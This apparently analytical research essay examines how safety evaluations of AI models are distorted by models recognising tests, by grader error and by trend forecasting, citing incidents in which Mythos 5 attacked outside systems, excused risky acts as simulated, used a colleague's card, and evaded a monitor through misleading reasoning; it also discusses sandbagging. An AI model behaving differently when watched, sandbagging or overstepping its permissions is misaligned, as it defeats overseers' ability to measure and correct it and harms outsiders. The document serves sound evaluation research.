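Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1.5% when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, the measured rate is 39.2%. If a later model has the same two rates but suspects a test in 96% of runs, the measured rate is 3.0%. An increase in suspicion alone could therefore produce a drop as large as the one from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. The 40% and 1.5% are invented, and nobody has published the real values, so this example doesn't show that suspicion caused the actual drop.

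The share of runs in which a model suspects a test is also hard to measure, because a model may recognise a test without writing this down. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified alignment as a purpose 45% of the time.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure, in which a model with tools for reading another model's internal activity looks for signs that awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the card gives 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with AISI's 96%, which comes from different scenarios and includes runs where the model merely considered that it might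 be in a test.

cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but says little about how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. This is a good criticism, because a model that notices every test and always acts the same would cause no problem for comparisons. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance. A model that notices only a tenth of tests but behaves completely differently in them would distort a safety score more.

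The problem has appeared at more than one company and in more than one year. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic called its most aligned model in 2025, was already far better than its predecessors at noticing tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

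### The dispute between Anthropic and AISI

On October 23, 2026, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) summarises their disagreement about why newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised they were being tested.

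Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment it published in September. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are deliberately impossible, and they reward the model only for accepting this and stopping. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. In its tests at the time, the version without them did slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

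For the later experiment, Anthropic took a saved copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of these tasks. It then scored each version from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, such as explaining away a rule or a sign that a target was real. Lower scores are better.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Saved copy, midway through training | 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment tasks | 2.8 |
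| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, because both final versions in this experiment started from the same copy of the model. A change in the training tasks evidently lowered the score. But the score came from simulations, and the extra tasks may also have taught the model to recognise alignment tests. Reporting how often each version showed signs of suspecting a test would help to determine whether they did. The experiment also measured biased reasoning rather than attacks, so it can't show how much of the later models' improvement came from training.

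AISI's main evidence is that awareness rose substantially in the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5, just as their rates of attack fell. Järviniemi and colleagues also read some of the transcripts and think that awareness may partly explain Opus 5.5's good results. However, the timing alone doesn't show that awareness caused the fall in attacks. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back from an attack, the models mainly wrote in their reasoning that it was harmful or out of scope. Written reasons can be misleading, but these fit Anthropic's explanation.

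Anthropic also found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severe actions less often than Mythos 5 even in runs where they had concluded that the environment was fake. Differences in how often the models reached that conclusion therefore can't explain the whole improvement. However, the models could still have suspected that the fake environment was an alignment test.

Training and awareness probably both contributed. The published evidence is too thin to say which mattered more.

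### Experiments that could separate training from awareness

The check that takes the least work uses existing runs. Researchers can set aside every run in which the model suspected an alignment test and compare only the rest. If Mythos 5.2 were suspicious in 96% of 1,000 runs, 40 would remain. If 2 of those were harmful, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% range of about 0.6% to 17%, well below 39%. But a model might fail to suspect a test mainly in the easiest scenarios, and it may have suspected a test in some of the 40 runs without writing that down.

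Researchers can avoid the first problem by choosing at random what to tell the model. The instructions would describe the exercise as a test of alignment in some runs and a test of hacking skill in others, and would not mention a test in the rest. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* describes an OpenAI experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol in which changing the stated purpose moved a score by as much as 74 percentage points. An effect that large could hide nearly any difference between two models. But a stated purpose can also act as an instruction, so this method may exaggerate the effect of a model's own suspicion.

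More realistic tests would give better evidence. In 2025, AISI built a tool that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. If such a tool cut Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested from 96% to 10% and its rate of harmful actions stayed near 3%, training would be the better explanation for the low rate. If the rate rose towards 39%, test awareness would be the better explanation. Realistic tests will probably keep getting harder to build, since newer models detect smaller inconsistencies in invented tool results.

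Stored transcripts of real incidents avoid part of this problem because their tool results are genuine. Anthropic used transcripts of three of its incidents to restart nine models just before the harmful decision, and recorded whether each model held back on its next turn. Mythos 5.1 held back in about 75% to 85% of restarts in all three incidents. Opus 5 held back every time in one, about half the time in another and almost never in the third. A comparison based on one transcript could therefore have made Opus 5 look better or much worse than Mythos 5.1, depending on the incident. The method also makes each model continue from another model's actions, which it might never have taken itself.

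A developer could also try to suppress the internal activity that goes with recognising a test, then run the same scenarios again. It should suppress unrelated activity in a separate set of runs, since any interference might make a model behave worse. If the rate of harm rises only when awareness of the test is suppressed, that awareness had been keeping the rate down.

None of these experiments can replace records of ordinary use. If a company applied the same definition of harm to random samples of real work by Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, it would not have to assume that tests resemble that work. It would still have to compare similar tasks, because customers may give a newer model harder jobs and more permissions. The samples would also have to be very large, because harmful actions are probably much rarer in real work than in scenarios designed to provoke them.

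### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Even if a model behaves naturally, its measured rate depends on the grader. Let p be the true share of harmful runs, r the grader's recall, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate m is:

m = r × p + f × (1 - p)

Suppose 2.5% of runs are harmful, and the grader catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The measured rate is:

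0.80 × 0.025 + 0.01 × 0.975 = 0.02975, or about 3.0%

If a new grader has the same recall but wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, the measured rate becomes about 4.0%. The system card would show an increase of a third, although the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

Someone who knows the grader's recall and false-positive rate can work backwards to the true rate:

p = (m - f) / (r - f)

For the new grader, this gives (0.0395 - 0.02) / (0.80 - 0.02) = 0.025, the correct 2.5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

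The next table applies it to Anthropic's two published rates, assuming a recall of 80% and three possible false-positive rates.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Mythos 5, measured at 39% | Mythos 5.2, measured at 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 48% | 2.7% |
| 3% | 47% | 0.1% |

Mythos 5's rate hardly changes, but Mythos 5.2's could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4%. Grader error of this kind can't explain the drop, but it makes the remaining risk hard to measure. If the measured rate is lower than the assumed false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number, which means the assumption is wrong or chance has affected the counts.

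Comparisons between models are more reliable than individual rates if the grader has the same error rates on both models. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by r - f, which is 0.79 in the first example, so it is too small but has the right sign. For this reason, Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates from a single grader.

A grader may not make the same errors on every model. Anthropic's monitor missed most of Mythos 5's harmful actions when it could read the model's misleading reasoning, and a grader could make the same mistake. Suppose two models are each harmful in 10% of runs, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs from both. If the second model's misleading reasoning is more persuasive, the grader's recall might be 80% on the first model and 20% on the second. Their measured rates would then be 8.9% and 2.9%, and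 the second model would look about three times as safe. Correcting the measured rates therefore requires a separate recall and false-positive rate for each model.

AISI used one model, Opus 5, as both the auditor and the grader in its 100 scenarios. This meant every model had the same grader, but Opus 5 was also one of the eight models being graded. If it graded reasoning like its own more leniently, the results would favour some models over others. Having people and another company's model regrade a sample would show whether this happened.

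### Repairing a series after the grader changes

Companies will want to replace their graders as better models come out. If they kept the old transcripts, they can regrade them with the new grader. In the earlier example, a spring model scored 3.0% with the old grader and an autumn model scored 4.0% with the new one. When the company regrades the spring transcripts, the spring model also scores about 4.0%, so the apparent increase came from the change of grader.

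Regrading only puts both models on the same scale. To find out how far that scale is from the truth, the company needs a fixed reference set of transcripts that people have carefully labelled. It might contain 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless transcripts:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts flagged, out of 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged, out of 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
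| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 2% |
| Measured rate | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Corrected rate | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The reference set has to be large, especially when harm is rare. If 10 of 1,000 harmless transcripts are false alarms, the actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With a measured rate of 3.0% and a recall of 80%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from about 1.5% to 3.1%. Checking more harmless transcripts, which are easy to find, narrows this range. Harmful transcripts are scarce, so the company may have to write some or provoke them in tests, and recall on those could differ from recall on natural cases.

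The set will also become outdated, because newer models may fail in ways that none of the old transcripts contain. A company can keep the original set unchanged to detect changes in the grader, and add a separate labelled batch from each new model to measure error rates for that model. People should label old and new transcripts together without knowing which model wrote them. Otherwise their standards could drift too.

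When the scenarios change, the company has to run the same models on both the old and new sets to link them, because regrading can't correct for the change. The same is true of a new version of an ability test.

A company also cannot keep using the same scenarios forever. Anthropic has made its three replications a standard part of testing before release, so its developers will see which ones a new model fails and may train it to do better. It has also published the full transcript of Mythos 5's attack on PyPI, a public library of Python software, for other researchers to study. Future models may learn to recognise the scenario from that transcript. A private set of scenarios that the training team never sees would help show whether a lower failure rate reflects better behaviour or familiarity with the test.

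## Can past records warn of what comes next?

In January 2026, a small team forecast that people will record 6 to 11 times as many AI incidents a year by 2030, using a statistical model based on past entries in the AI Incident Database. Sidhu and colleagues note that forecasting incidents is established practice in fields such as aviation and disease control but has barely begun in AI.

The model assumes that the expected number of incidents grows by a constant factor each year, and that this factor changed in 2021, when the recorded number began to rise sharply. A simple version is:

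expected incidents in year t = e^(a + b × t + c × max(0, t - 2021))

The expected number grows by a factor of e^b each year before 2021 and by e^(b + c) each year afterwards. The fit gives extra weight to recent years. A second model divides the total among seven kinds of risk and predicts the fastest growth in deliberate misuse, misinformation and failures of system safety.

Growth of 6 to 11 times over five years works out to 43% to 62% a year. According to the AI Index, recorded incidents grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Five more years of 55% growth would give about nine times as many, so the forecast is mostly a continuation of the recent trend. The team acknowledges that growth would probably level off once people had fully adopted AI, and that the model leaves out the effects of new laws.

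The team tested the method by using earlier data to predict 2022 to 2024. The method didn't always beat a simple extension of the recent average, but it did much better in 2024, when the count jumped. The team then used the errors from this test to set a 90% range for its forecast to 2030, though three years of errors are little evidence for a range that extends that far.

The database's incident numbers allow a rough early check of the forecast. Editors assigned 358 new numbers between May and mid-November 2026, a pace of about 660 a year. The forecast growth of 43% to 62% from the 362 incidents in 2025 would give only about 520 to 590. The count therefore seems to be growing faster than forecast, but some of the new entries describe old events, and editors found others by searching Kosovo's local news.

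As the team says, the model forecasts recorded incidents rather than harm, so an editor's decision can affect the result. The forecast is more useful for planning how many staff an incident database needs than for estimating how dangerous AI will be.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes predicting a harm's stage rather than the number of incidents. A harm might be rare, expanding rapidly, common and uncontrolled, or common but contained. In one invented example, a harm that is rare now has a 65% chance of staying rare and a 30% chance of starting to expand rapidly. A regulator could then match its response to the stage.

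The paper tested this kind of warning on 75 self-driving car incidents over 128 months, more than half of which had no incidents. It concluded that the statistics were inadequate on their own and should inform experts' decisions. Experts relying on these records would still get warnings late, because incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported.

### How earlier capability forecasts turned out

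Capability tests can give an earlier signal than incident records, because developers can run them before they release a model. Some past trends in test results are now old enough to compare with what happened next.

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every seven months (METR, 2026). In January 2026, it published faster rates for more recent periods. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. The table extends each trend for a year from that point.

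| Trend | Horizon it predicts for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 16 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (since 2023) | 34 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days (since 2024) | 86 hours |
| METR's measurement of GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

Extending the seven-month doubling trend gave a time horizon less than half the actual one, while the 131-day trend came close. METR had also noted in 2025 that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. The rise from 5 to 40 hours fits that early estimate, at one doubling every four months, but the estimate was based on only six data points.

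The comparison depends heavily on the starting value. The upper limit of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its main estimate. If the true horizon was that high, the seven-month trend would have predicted about 38 hours and seemed almost exactly right. METR also added longer tasks before its November measurements, so the start and end points come from different tests.

In early 2026, one forecaster predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The forecaster had allowed for a recent speed-up, so the prediction was higher than the long-run trend implied, but it was still too low.

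AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. By February 2026, the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

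AISI had warned readers not to treat its report as a forecast, but anyone who planned defences around the eight-month figure would have had too little time. These errors were all underestimates because progress sped up, and the same methods would overestimate future capability if progress slowed down.

Even a correct trend leaves many questions open. AISI concluded that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach particular capability thresholds, or how well AI will perform against companies' defended systems (quoted in Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). METR (2026) says that different reasonable ways of choosing longer tasks could produce quite different time-horizon trends.

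METR also explains why it is hard to forecast when a model will become very reliable. Measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. A model with 99% reliability would fail only about three of those 300, so a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If errors made 2% of tasks impossible, every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

### Turning a score into a trigger

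*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. They can include "if-then" commitments to put particular safeguards in place if a model passes a certain capability threshold.

Suppose a developer decides that a model with a 40-hour time horizon on hacking tasks needs stronger safeguards, which take six months to build. If horizons double every four months, work has to begin at a lower score:

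trigger = threshold / 2^(time needed / doubling time) = 40 / 2^(6/4) = 14 hours

A developer who assumed a doubling time of eight months would wait until a model reached 24 hours to start building safeguards. Models would reach 40 hours three months later, when the safeguards were half built.

An early trigger is also useful because the test may still work at that level. Until its November update, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A company using those tasks could have noticed when a model passed 14 hours, but not when it passed 40.

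Safety analyses can also fall behind new releases. A pilot risk report from Anthropic (2025) drew on capability tests, alignment audits and monitoring data for Claude Opus 4. Its conclusions covered Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

Noisy scores are a problem even when they arrive on time. Suppose a score of 16 hours triggers safeguards, and the test has a 95% chance of giving a result between half and double the true value. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours would have about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 16 and not triggering them. If the developer acted on any score above 8 hours, that chance would fall below 1%, but a model with a true horizon of 10 hours would then trigger the safeguards about three-quarters of the time.

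In 2025 several companies accepted this kind of false alarm for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Their caution seems right when a missed danger could be catastrophic and the safeguards mainly inconvenience some legitimate researchers.

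AISI's tests suggest that such safeguards can make misuse harder. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a way to get the earlier system to answer a wide range of prohibited biological questions, but more than seven hours to do the same with the later one. The comparison doesn't show that a capability threshold caused the improvement, and AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

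A trigger can also fail because testing doesn't bring out a model's full abilities. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave a leading model, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Attackers could do the same work, so a developer should make a serious effort to raise the score before concluding that a model is below the threshold.

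A model could deliberately score low on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for written reasoning about doing this and found none. Even if the search missed nothing, such reasoning could still occur in up to about one run in 900. The search also couldn't detect a model that held back without writing about it, and AISI found that models can sandbag when asked to.

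### What tests and incidents add to each other

When a capability test shows that models can do something new, developers have a new kind of failure to look for in their logs. By early 2026, AISI's hacking results had given companies good reason to search their records for unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's first such incident happened that January, but the company didn't start its search until July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar case.

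Records of which tools agents can use help in the same way. AISI classified more than 1,000 public connections between AI agents and financial software. From December 2024 to July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. These records don't show that anything went wrong, but a bank that saw the trend could start checking its logs for transfers nobody had approved.

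Incidents, in turn, reveal which tests are missing. Anthropic runs hacking tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. These tests measure whether a model can break into a system, while separate audits check for signs that it might behave badly. In its September account of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as these incidents showed.

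The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and couldn't be solved within the permitted limits. It has since added one, and is adapting its tests to include impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs with thousands of steps. The runs in the real incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a short test could have ended before a model reached the point of attacking an outsider.

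Anthropic also used transcripts of three of the incidents to test its safeguards, including a classifier that checks each action by Anthropic's coding agent before it takes effect.

| Model in the incident | Share of actions the classifier would have blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% |
| Internal research model | 7% |

The third result may be so low because the classifier was instructed to allow ordinary hacking exercises, and this run closely resembled one. A test made only of obvious attacks would not have exposed that weakness.

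Adding a test after each incident helps prevent a repeat, but the next failure may combine different conditions. Anthropic expects other gaps to remain. Testers could look for them by changing one feature of a known incident at a time, for example by replacing the hacking exercise with an accounting task that the agent can't finish honestly.

### Near misses as precursors

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows how near misses can warn of a disaster. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after seals in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Hot gas had damaged seals on seven earlier flights without causing an accident.

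Before Challenger's last launch, engineers and managers discussed whether cold made the seals more dangerous. They compared only the flights with damage, some of them in warm weather, and saw no clear pattern. The commission that investigated the disaster also looked at the undamaged flights. Damage had occurred on all four flights with seals below 65°F, but on only three of about 20 warmer ones. The air temperature at Challenger's last launch was about 36°F. People could see this strong warning only by comparing the damaged flights with the undamaged ones.

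Anthropic's models had also shown milder warning signs. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices with competitors, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running programs for users' passwords and other credentials. Anthropic had described such behaviour in its system cards but had not expected anything as serious as the incidents.

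After the incidents, Anthropic also looked for mild cases in its training records. In some, a model recognised a rule and then found an excuse to break it. In a narrower group, the model did something risky or dishonest on mock websites and programs, and excused it because they were simulated. In one of these cases, Mythos 5 paid with a colleague's card without clear permission. The table compares the rates of these cases late in training with the results of Anthropic's later simulation of the hacking incident.

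| Model | Excuses for breaking a rule | Risky acts excused as simulated | Severe actions in the hacking simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 0.089% | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 0.14% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.21% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 0.022% | 33% |

Neither rate would have identified Mythos 5 as the most dangerous model. It made the fewest excuses of the four, and Opus 5 had a higher rate of risky acts that it excused as simulated. The rates are hard to compare because the models trained on different mixes of tasks, and four models are too few to show whether such precursors can predict severe behaviour.

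The content of the mild cases was more informative than their number. In them, Mythos 5 was already excusing its actions with the assumption it would later use during its real attack. A careful reader could have asked what would happen if the model made that assumption on the real internet, and built the missing test. Near-miss records may therefore be more useful at first for designing tests than for calculating risk.

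Few countries have a system for sharing such cases. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) examined public information about 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Sidhu and colleagues likewise find no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect them.

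### Do higher capability scores mean more harm?

The International AI Safety Report uses both capability tests and evidence from real use. On cyberattacks, for example, it cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in their operations. The two kinds of evidence together make the risk more credible than either would alone, but they don't show how many more attacks to expect when a test score rises by 10 points.

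Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Their report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't include the incidents involving that summer's successor models.

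AISI's trends report combines tests of more than 30 models with surveys, experiments and usage data. One of its examples shows why a rising score may not lead to a matching rise in harm. Larger models were better at changing people's political views in conversation. But when AISI compared people who used a chatbot to research political issues with people who searched the internet, both groups learned almost the same amount, and the chatbot users didn't end up believing more misinformation. Other studies have found different results, and a model that someone deliberately set up to mislead voters could do more damage.

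Safeguards also weaken the link between capability and harm. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attempts to make them break their rules. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI thinks a developer's effort on safeguards matters much more, so two equally capable models could have very different rates of misuse.

AISI has since paired incidents with test results more directly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

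AISI's trends report doesn't test whether capability scores predict incident rates, because it uses surveys and usage data rather than incident counts. Such a test would need capability scores recorded before each model's release and harm rates from ordinary use afterward, with harm defined the same way throughout. Researchers could fit the relationship on older models and then check how well it predicts the harm rates of newer ones.

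Analysts would also have to compare similar jobs and record each model's safeguards. A developer may give its most capable model the strongest safeguards, which could make capability look harmless. Only the developer, or an outsider with access to its logs, could make this comparison.
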